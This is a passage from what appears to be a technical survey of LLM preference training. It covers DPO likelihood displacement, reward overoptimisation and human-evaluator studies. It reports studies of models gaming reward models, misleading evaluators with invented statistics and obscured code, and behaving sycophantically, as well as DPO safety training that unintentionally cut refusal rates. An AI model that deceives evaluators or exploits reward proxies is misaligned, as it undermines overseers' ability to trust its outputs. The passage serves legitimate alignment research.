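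*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), compared fixed and fresh data more directly. The researchers started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct and varied how often training refreshed the model that writes the responses. They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that drops the critic and compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. An answer checker supplied the labels for mathematics, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied them for general chat.

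| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO on fixed responses | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first column comes from policies trained on mathematics and the other two from policies trained on chat, with GPT-4 models as judges. DPO on fixed responses was clearly behind on all three benchmarks. With fresh responses, DPO was about level with GRPO, ahead on one chat benchmark and behind on the other. In mathematics, refreshing the responses only every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. This suggests that much of DPO's disadvantage in earlier comparisons came from its fixed data rather than its loss.

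In the chat experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards length, so they chose checkpoints by a score that corrected for length. Even so, the online DPO policy that raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 50.4 got only 35.0% of the MATH-500 problems right, compared with 47.4% before training. The chat benchmarks alone would not have revealed this decline.

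## Where DPO moves probability

The DPO loss depends only on the odds between two recorded responses, so it can fall even when both become less likely. In a made-up example, people prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a question, and the reference model occasionally answers "Yes".

| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Policy A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
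| Policy B | 26.4% | 3.3% | 70.3% |

Both trained policies make "No" eight times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely in the reference model. With beta at 0.1, this lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626 in both cases. But policy A answers "No" more often than the reference model did, while policy B usually answers "Yes".

Policy B shows likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls while the preference loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues coined the term in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), though several groups had already seen the effect. It is still a problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that describe it, and *ACPO* (2026) found it in models that take images as well as text. In those models, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly and then declined after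 about 1,000 steps of DPO.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For long answers, the effect depends on whether similar answers also become rarer and on what replaces them. A drop in the probability of the exact text of the preferred response hardly matters, because a model might write that sequence of 200 tokens less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts anyway.

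### One prompt and one token

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it would still occur without these complications. Each of their prompts was a question about whether the model would make a certain statement, and each answer was a single token. They fine-tuned three models on such answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with beta at 0.1. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

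The probability of the preferred token still fell. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. This was benign, because nearly all of the lost probability went to "yes" and to versions with a leading space, which count as separate tokens. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01. This was more worrying, because "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In a few runs with Gemma-2B, training on the same pair also raised the probability of "yes" or "Yeah".

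These figures are the largest falls between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, not the change from the start of training to the end. The shift towards the opposite answer did occur, but it was short-lived. In Llama, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply in the first few steps and then collapsed. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" finished 0.84 higher than it started.

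Displacement also occurred with the IPO loss and in models that had not gone through the fine-tuning stage, so it does not require fine-tuning, though fine-tuning may make it worse.

### How similar responses cause displacement

A language model chooses its next token in two steps. It first turns the text so far into a vector *h*, called the hidden embedding. Each token *z* in the vocabulary has its own vector *W*_z, called its unembedding, and the model scores the token by the inner product of *W*_z and *h*. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities. For one-token answers, therefore,

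$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{No})}{\pi(\text{Never})} = \langle W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}},\, h\rangle.$$

Training increases this quantity by moving *h* in the direction *W*_No − *W*_Never. This also changes every other token's score in proportion to the inner product of that token's unembedding with the same direction.

Suppose that each unembedding is a single number: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Then *W*_No − *W*_Never is +1, so training increases *h*. An increase of log 4, or 1.39, multiplies the weight of "Yes" by four, divides that of "No" by four and divides that of "Never" by sixteen. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives exactly the probabilities of policy B. Increasing *h* lowers "Never" relative to "No", but it also raises "Yes", and "No" loses probability because its unembedding is negative, like that of "Never".

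The same thing can happen with real unembeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. For every pair of tokens that Razin and colleagues examined, the difference between the two unembeddings had a larger component perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding than along it. Tokens unrelated or opposite in meaning to the preferred one can therefore gain the most probability.

Training also adjusts the unembeddings, and this can push the preferred token back up. If *h* stayed fixed and only the unembeddings changed, the log-probability of a preferred token would change at a rate proportional to

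$$\big(1 - \pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\,\|h\|^2,$$

which is never negative. Razin and colleagues use this result against an earlier explanation by Ren and Sutherland, the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down a rejected response sends its probability mainly to tokens that were already likely. In the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, *h* is fixed, so the preferred token could not have lost probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) still describes squeezing as one of the ways in which DPO redistributes probability. The proof does not rule that out, but it shows that squeezing alone cannot explain the fall.

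### The CHES score

In a longer response, the model computes a hidden embedding before each token. If two responses produce similar embeddings, an update that makes the rejected one less likely tends to make the preferred one less likely too. Razin and colleagues turned this into a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Write *H*_w for the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and *H*_l for the sum along the rejected one. Then

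$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The first term estimates how much training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of the preferred one. The second estimates how much training toward the preferred response raises its probability. A higher score predicts more displacement.

The derivation makes two simplifications. It treats every hidden embedding as a parameter that training can change freely, although in a real network the embeddings all depend on shared weights. It also sets the coefficients on the inner products to one, whereas in the exact formula they range from −2 to 2. Only about 69% of the coefficients that Razin and colleagues measured were positive.

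The score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked preference pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO separately on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its preferred responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict the effect: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and a comparison of only their final hidden embeddings.

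Length may account for part of this success. Inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive, so the score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the preferred one. The researchers therefore replaced the sums in the score with averages for their next experiment.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues next tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was treated as the better one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

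The models already refused most of these requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. When asked to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, for example, Llama declined and offered other help in both responses, in slightly different words. Training on such a pair teaches the policy to prefer one refusal over another, but the pair contains no compliant response for it to learn to avoid.

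One pass of DPO over about 370 pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. After training, Llama wrote the pyramid-scheme email. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the drop in refusals.

The researchers then compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss, which rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. They tuned its weight to give the highest refusal rate. The second used different pairs, each containing a refusal from one of various models and a response that complied. People had labelled which responses refused and which complied. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

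| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma (nats) | Same, Llama (nats) | Effect on refusal rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on the original pairs | −59 | −48 | Large drop |
| With a supervised term | +20 | +29 | Prevented the drop |
| On human-labelled pairs | +55 | +25 | Prevented the drop |
| On the 5% with the lowest CHES scores | −46 | −28 | Larger gain than with the supervised term |

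Filtering worked better than the supervised term, even though the preferred responses still lost a lot of probability. So a fall in their likelihood does not by itself mean that behaviour is getting worse, and raising it is not the surest way to improve behaviour.

The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, so a control with 18 random pairs would be needed to separate the effect of choosing better pairs from the effect of training on far fewer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Pairs that contrasted a refusal with a compliant response tended to score lower than pairs in which both responses refused or both complied. A developer who already has refusal labels could therefore select contrasting pairs directly, and the score would be more useful for qualities that are harder to label.

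### Why some decline is expected

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that a decline in the likelihood of preferred responses is normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before they run DPO. If the model has learned to write responses like these, an average over the preferred responses is roughly an average over its own outputs, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;=\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

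This KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, but it also starts at zero and cannot be negative. Any change to the policy, even an improvement, therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's responses. For example, to write better summaries than those in its training data, a policy has to write summaries like those less often.

In their experiments on Reddit summaries, the win rate first rose as the likelihood of preferred responses fell, then dropped as the likelihood fell further. They conclude that some fall in likelihood is necessary for improvement in the standard process. The curve is consistent with this, but it does not show that the fall in likelihood caused either the rise or the later drop in win rate, because both likelihood and win rate change as the policy drifts.

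The argument is weaker for the safety experiment, where the model wrote both responses in each pair, because the same calculation then applies to preferred and rejected responses taken together. On average, the preferred responses can gain as long as the rejected ones lose at least as much, and they did gain with the supervised term. Some displacement is inevitable when the preferred responses are typical of the reference model, but not in every use of DPO.

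Distinguishing benign from catastrophic displacement resolves most of the apparent conflict. A Reddit post has many good summaries, so probability that leaves the ones in the dataset can move to others that are as good or better. In the safety experiment, it moved to harmful answers. In mathematics, almost any displacement does harm because only a few responses to a problem are correct. Razin and colleagues suggest that this explains why DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks in earlier work.

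### Likelihood and quality on a standard dataset

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured displacement on ordinary preference data by training Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback. The average log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses also fell on held-out pairs. Many pairs in the dataset are very similar. In one, both responses are just "Female". In another, the only difference is that one response explains that Dan, who gets a coke, is the protagonist. On 71% of the test pairs, a small step that lowered the probability of the rejected response would also have lowered that of the preferred one.

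Their remedy multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor *f* below 1:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Setting *f* below 1 weakens the push against the rejected response. Lowering *f* raised the probability of preferred responses, but the policy then ranked fewer pairs correctly. Values just below 1 reduced ranking accuracy only slightly. When the researchers instead strengthened the push by setting *f* to 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

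Perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5 with *f* at 0.95 and 19.0 with ordinary DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so each token of these responses was on average about four times less likely under DPO. But this setting did not beat DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations scored here by GPT-4o. Llama scored 6.44 with it and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen scored 6.88 with both. Some other settings beat DPO, with best scores of 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen, while *f* at 0.5 did clearly worse for both models.

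Yang, Jiang and colleagues also report that their method consistently beat DPO in direct comparisons when *f* was close to 1. But the judge assessed answers partly by how close they were to the dataset's preferred answer, which favours a method designed to keep that answer likely. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), two other methods meant to prevent displacement scored about half as high as plain DPO on the same dataset, again with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One of them adds the supervised term that had prevented the drop in refusals.

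### Pairs from models of similar strength

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied how the difference in quality between two responses affects what a model learns. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which the preferred response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. Training it only to imitate the preferred responses reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO barely changed the average when both responses had three headings.

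DPO had learned the difference between the responses and extrapolated it far beyond either of them. Responses with three headings must have become rare, although people reading the data would have seen three as the target. This is displacement along the intended direction, and it can produce responses that are better than any in the data or absurd, depending on how far the policy moves.

This was useful in a larger experiment with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed supervised fine-tuning. Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the larger Qwen model averaged only 57.5. Training it instead on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave an average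 of 63.0.

They then built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o rated samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's benchmark performance after training improved as the gap in ratings between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Only two datasets made Tülu worse than before training. Both used preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter model, with rejected responses from the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other. The likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses both fell during these runs.

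One possible reason is that the two responses in each pair differed only slightly in quality, since strong models of the same family are likely to write similar responses. Geng and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that both responses were much better than what Tülu could write, so pushing their probabilities down suppressed good behaviour. Neither explanation is complete, because pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with the 14-billion-parameter one also combined two strong models of similar size but did not leave Tülu worse than it started. The researchers leave open which properties of a pair matter besides the size of the quality gap.

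### From small experiments to full training runs

The single-token experiments show that displacement doesn't require a large dataset or long responses, and they let us see exactly where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues say that even with their theory, it is hard to describe which longer responses will gain probability. The theory also covers only the direction of change at a given moment, and in the single-token runs that direction sometimes reversed within 25 steps.

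Developers often train a model further on its own responses after it has learned to refuse, so pairs of two refusals can easily arise in practice, as they did in the safety experiment. But the experiment was an unusually severe test, because the data contained only unsafe prompts and the researchers used the highest learning rate they tried that still lowered the loss. The fall from 74.4% to 33.4% shows that DPO can reverse the behaviour it is meant to teach, but it can't be used to estimate the effect in a commercial model trained on a broad mixture of data. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully.

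Small experiments can also understate the problem, because a large dataset adds interference between pairs. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response and another response with a similar meaning both became more likely. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that pairs from other prompts can deepen the fall, even when they share no answers with the original pair. A developer who checks each pair separately could therefore miss displacement that appears only when the policy trains on all of them together.

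## Experiments with human evaluators

In a simulated experiment, the judge is right by definition, but people make mistakes. A reward model trained on their choices learns those mistakes too. For example, if labellers approve confident answers without checking them, training can raise both proxy reward and human approval without making the answers more accurate. Detecting this requires both human evaluators and an independent record of which answers are correct.

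### Summaries that people could see were bad

OpenAI measured overoptimisation with human judges two years before Gao and colleagues simulated it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained reward models on their choices. They then trained policies using PPO with a KL penalty, much as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT.

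In a 2019 project by several of the same researchers, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the team trained its labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

With moderate optimisation, the method worked well. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The final policies were 14 to 18 nats from their supervised starting points.

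Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model. They took an earlier model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and optimised a series of policies against it with different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Their preference for the policy's summaries rose at first, then fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

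The paper prints summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a profane plea for help. Most of the other examples follow the same template regardless of topic, though they still convey each post's rough gist.

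Any reader would notice that something was wrong with these summaries. The labellers' judgement was sound, and only the reward model had failed. The team could have corrected the reward model by collecting labels on the new summaries, as it had done throughout the project.

The same experiments hint that labels may get noisier as the policy improves, a problem that is harder to fix. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with one another 71% of the time. When both came from the model trained on human feedback, they agreed 60% of the time, though with a standard error of 6 points. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%. Good summaries are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, which may explain both drops.

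### Wrong answers that people approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for failures that people would miss. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward records whether an answer is correct. The human reward records whether a person with limited time approves it. The training reward is the proxy that PPO optimises. If people and the training reward share a weakness, a policy that learns to exploit the training reward may also fool people.

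Measuring all three requires tasks with known answers, and the researchers used two. The first uses QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. The second uses APPS, a programming benchmark. The model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

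The experiments used two training rewards for question answering. One was a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study. The other was a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and vote for the better of two models' responses. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

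The policies had 7 billion parameters. For question answering, 35 evaluators recruited through Upwork had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

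| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF (%) | 42.9, 58.5 | 40.8, 48.2 | 31.3, 45.7 |
| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF (%) | 41.0, 65.1 | 46.7, 70.2 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rates in the last row cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than chance after training. In that setting, about half the answers were wrong and the false positive rate rose by 24 points, but overall approval rose by only 6 points, so the evaluators probably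 also rejected a larger share of the correct answers than before.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' comments to see how this happened. Before RLHF, the model often made up irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked.

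Wrong programs became harder to read after RLHF, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed them all. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people do not account for the result. Evaluators spent at least as long on the outputs from after RLHF as on those from before it, so reduced effort does not explain the errors either. When the researchers trained on the oracle reward instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

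Other features of the design limit the conclusions we can draw. Reading a 5,000-token passage in full takes about 15 minutes, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the argument or search for the relevant lines. Real labellers often work just as quickly, but a developer who suspected a problem could give them more time. The programming reward imitated the evaluators' habits, so the overlap between the errors it missed and the errors people missed was partly built in. With only 10 programmers, the rise in their error rate barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049).

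### The re-evaluation

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had wanted to build on the experiment, raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reran the question-answering code with the general reward and reproduced the original training result, in which proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, and the supervised model it started from already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

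They traced this to missing information. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy, and GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward plausible arguments but could not check facts. The original paper mentions neither restriction and describes its set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline. In the programming task, the code also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

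Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. Under these conditions, writing correct answers was the better way to earn reward.

They conclude that the missing information was the sole cause of the reward hacking, but one of their runs contradicts this. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the information again, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. The choice of model or prompt must therefore matter too. Their definition is also narrower than the original concern, which was that approval rises while correctness does not improve. A policy with chance accuracy could still have become more persuasive, but they did not ask people to judge its answers. They also did not rerun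 the programming task or the task-specific reward.

The original team replied that the reward models were flawed by design, since real supervisors also lack the time and information to check everything. They still describe the deception as unintended, because they neither prompted the policy to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

The human verdicts remain valid, because people did approve more wrong answers after this training, even with the passage in front of them. The study supports the claim that if neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts, RLHF can produce arguments that fool even people who could have checked them. It does not reliably estimate how often this happens when a developer supplies the relevant information. The critics, Chandna and colleagues, consider the underlying risk plausible and object only that the reported effects are inflated.

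### Whether people reward sycophancy

Researchers also look for human error in the preference data. They have paid most attention to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. If labellers prefer sycophantic answers, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score those answers highly too.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, then examined 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the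 user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices 71% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred, though not always the strongest. People also favoured truthful answers. Other things being equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

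Strong optimisation can turn a preference of this size into a much stronger tendency in the model's responses. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry model. With beta at 0.1, the exact RLHF solution multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by *e*^2.4, or about 11. If an agreeable answer and a disagreeable one start out equally likely and are otherwise equal, the optimal policy gives the agreeable one 92% of the time, even though the reward model in this example represents people's preferences without error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of such amplification.

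Real answers also differ in other respects, which fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues found when they optimised responses against the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. With both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-*n* gave more truthful answers when they prompted the same reward model with a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, so selecting answers by the ordinary scores lost some truthfulness that the model could detect.

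In a further test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that the responses that people judged came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive. The human results therefore show that people can fall for such answers, but not that ordinary training produces them.

However, a model should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study at Meta of three datasets of human choices. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, for the last of which annotators in five countries compared responses. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set, its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched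 the majority view of three researchers 92% of the time.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims (points) | Valid factual claims (points) | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
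| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, but the largest figure in the table is for Chatbot Arena users who made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, relying on the average is risky, because a policy can learn to agree in exactly the situations where people reward agreement most.

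The datasets also differ in who chose between the answers. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF workers judged as though they had written the request, and Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values. People may be poor judges of answers that criticise their own behaviour. This matters when developers train a model on its users' ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew for sycophancy in 2025.

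### Whether training amplifies it

Sycophancy in a finished model need not come mainly from a weak preference for agreement in the data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at every stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, and flatters people who ask for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

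The largest single rise after fine-tuning was 11.7 points on the opinion benchmark. It came from OLMo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no preference pairs.

These results count against the common assumption that preference training creates most sycophancy, but they are weaker evidence about human preferences than the title suggests. The preference data for these models came largely from other models, not from people. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences could have entered that way, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested each model only at the strength of optimisation its developers had chosen, so the study cannot show whether stronger optimisation would increase sycophancy. Their analysis of the models' internal activations did suggest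 that the preferred responses were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three datasets.

Other comparisons suggest the opposite. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. Results seem to depend on the model, the data and the kind of sycophancy.

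When a language model replaces the human judge, its instructions can create a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised versions showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The effect is small given that the researchers picked the values to produce it, but it shows that removing human labellers does not by itself remove the incentive to agree.

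### Why human studies are few and small

Only human studies can reveal the mistakes that people share with the reward models trained on their choices, but these studies are slow. Telling an approval rate of 60% from one of 57% takes roughly 2,000 judgements for each point on an optimisation curve. That is 100 hours of work at three minutes per judgement, and more than 300 hours at ten minutes. The whole study by Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling for their training data, and said that the expense kept them from running some of the comparisons they wanted.

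Better judgements require even more labelling. In the summarisation study, using the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Evaluators also remember questions they have already seen, so testing each new policy requires new questions or new people.

Researchers also need to know which answers are correct, and this restricts them to tasks such as reading comprehension and programming. Most chatbot requests have no answer key. Experts with plenty of time can write one for a few hundred questions, but they too may miss errors in work that is too difficult for them to judge.

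Neither of the two main experiments could show whether people keep approving a policy's answers after further optimisation has begun to make them less correct. Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation but measured quality only by human judgement. Wen and colleagues checked human judgement against the truth, but only at two points, before and after training.

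## Models compared before and after preference training

Researchers can look for many other side effects without human judges by running the same automatic tests on a model before and after preference training. But two measurements can't show whether a side effect grows with optimisation pressure, and few studies vary the strength of the training.

### Benchmark losses in InstructGPT

When Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model with PPO, its scores fell on four standard benchmarks. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and many DROP questions also require counting or arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a short description. The fourth benchmark tests French-to-English translation. Every model in the table has 175 billion parameters and was prompted with a few worked examples.

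| Benchmark (measure) | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO accounts for most of the loss on three of these benchmarks, but on HellaSwag the model with only supervised fine-tuning scored even lower than the PPO model. Supervised fine-tuning also accounts for most of the loss on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. The score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.8 after fine-tuning and 13.1 after PPO. Other scores rose. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, PPO raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 25% to 75%.

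The remedy, PPO-ptx, keeps some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. It adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

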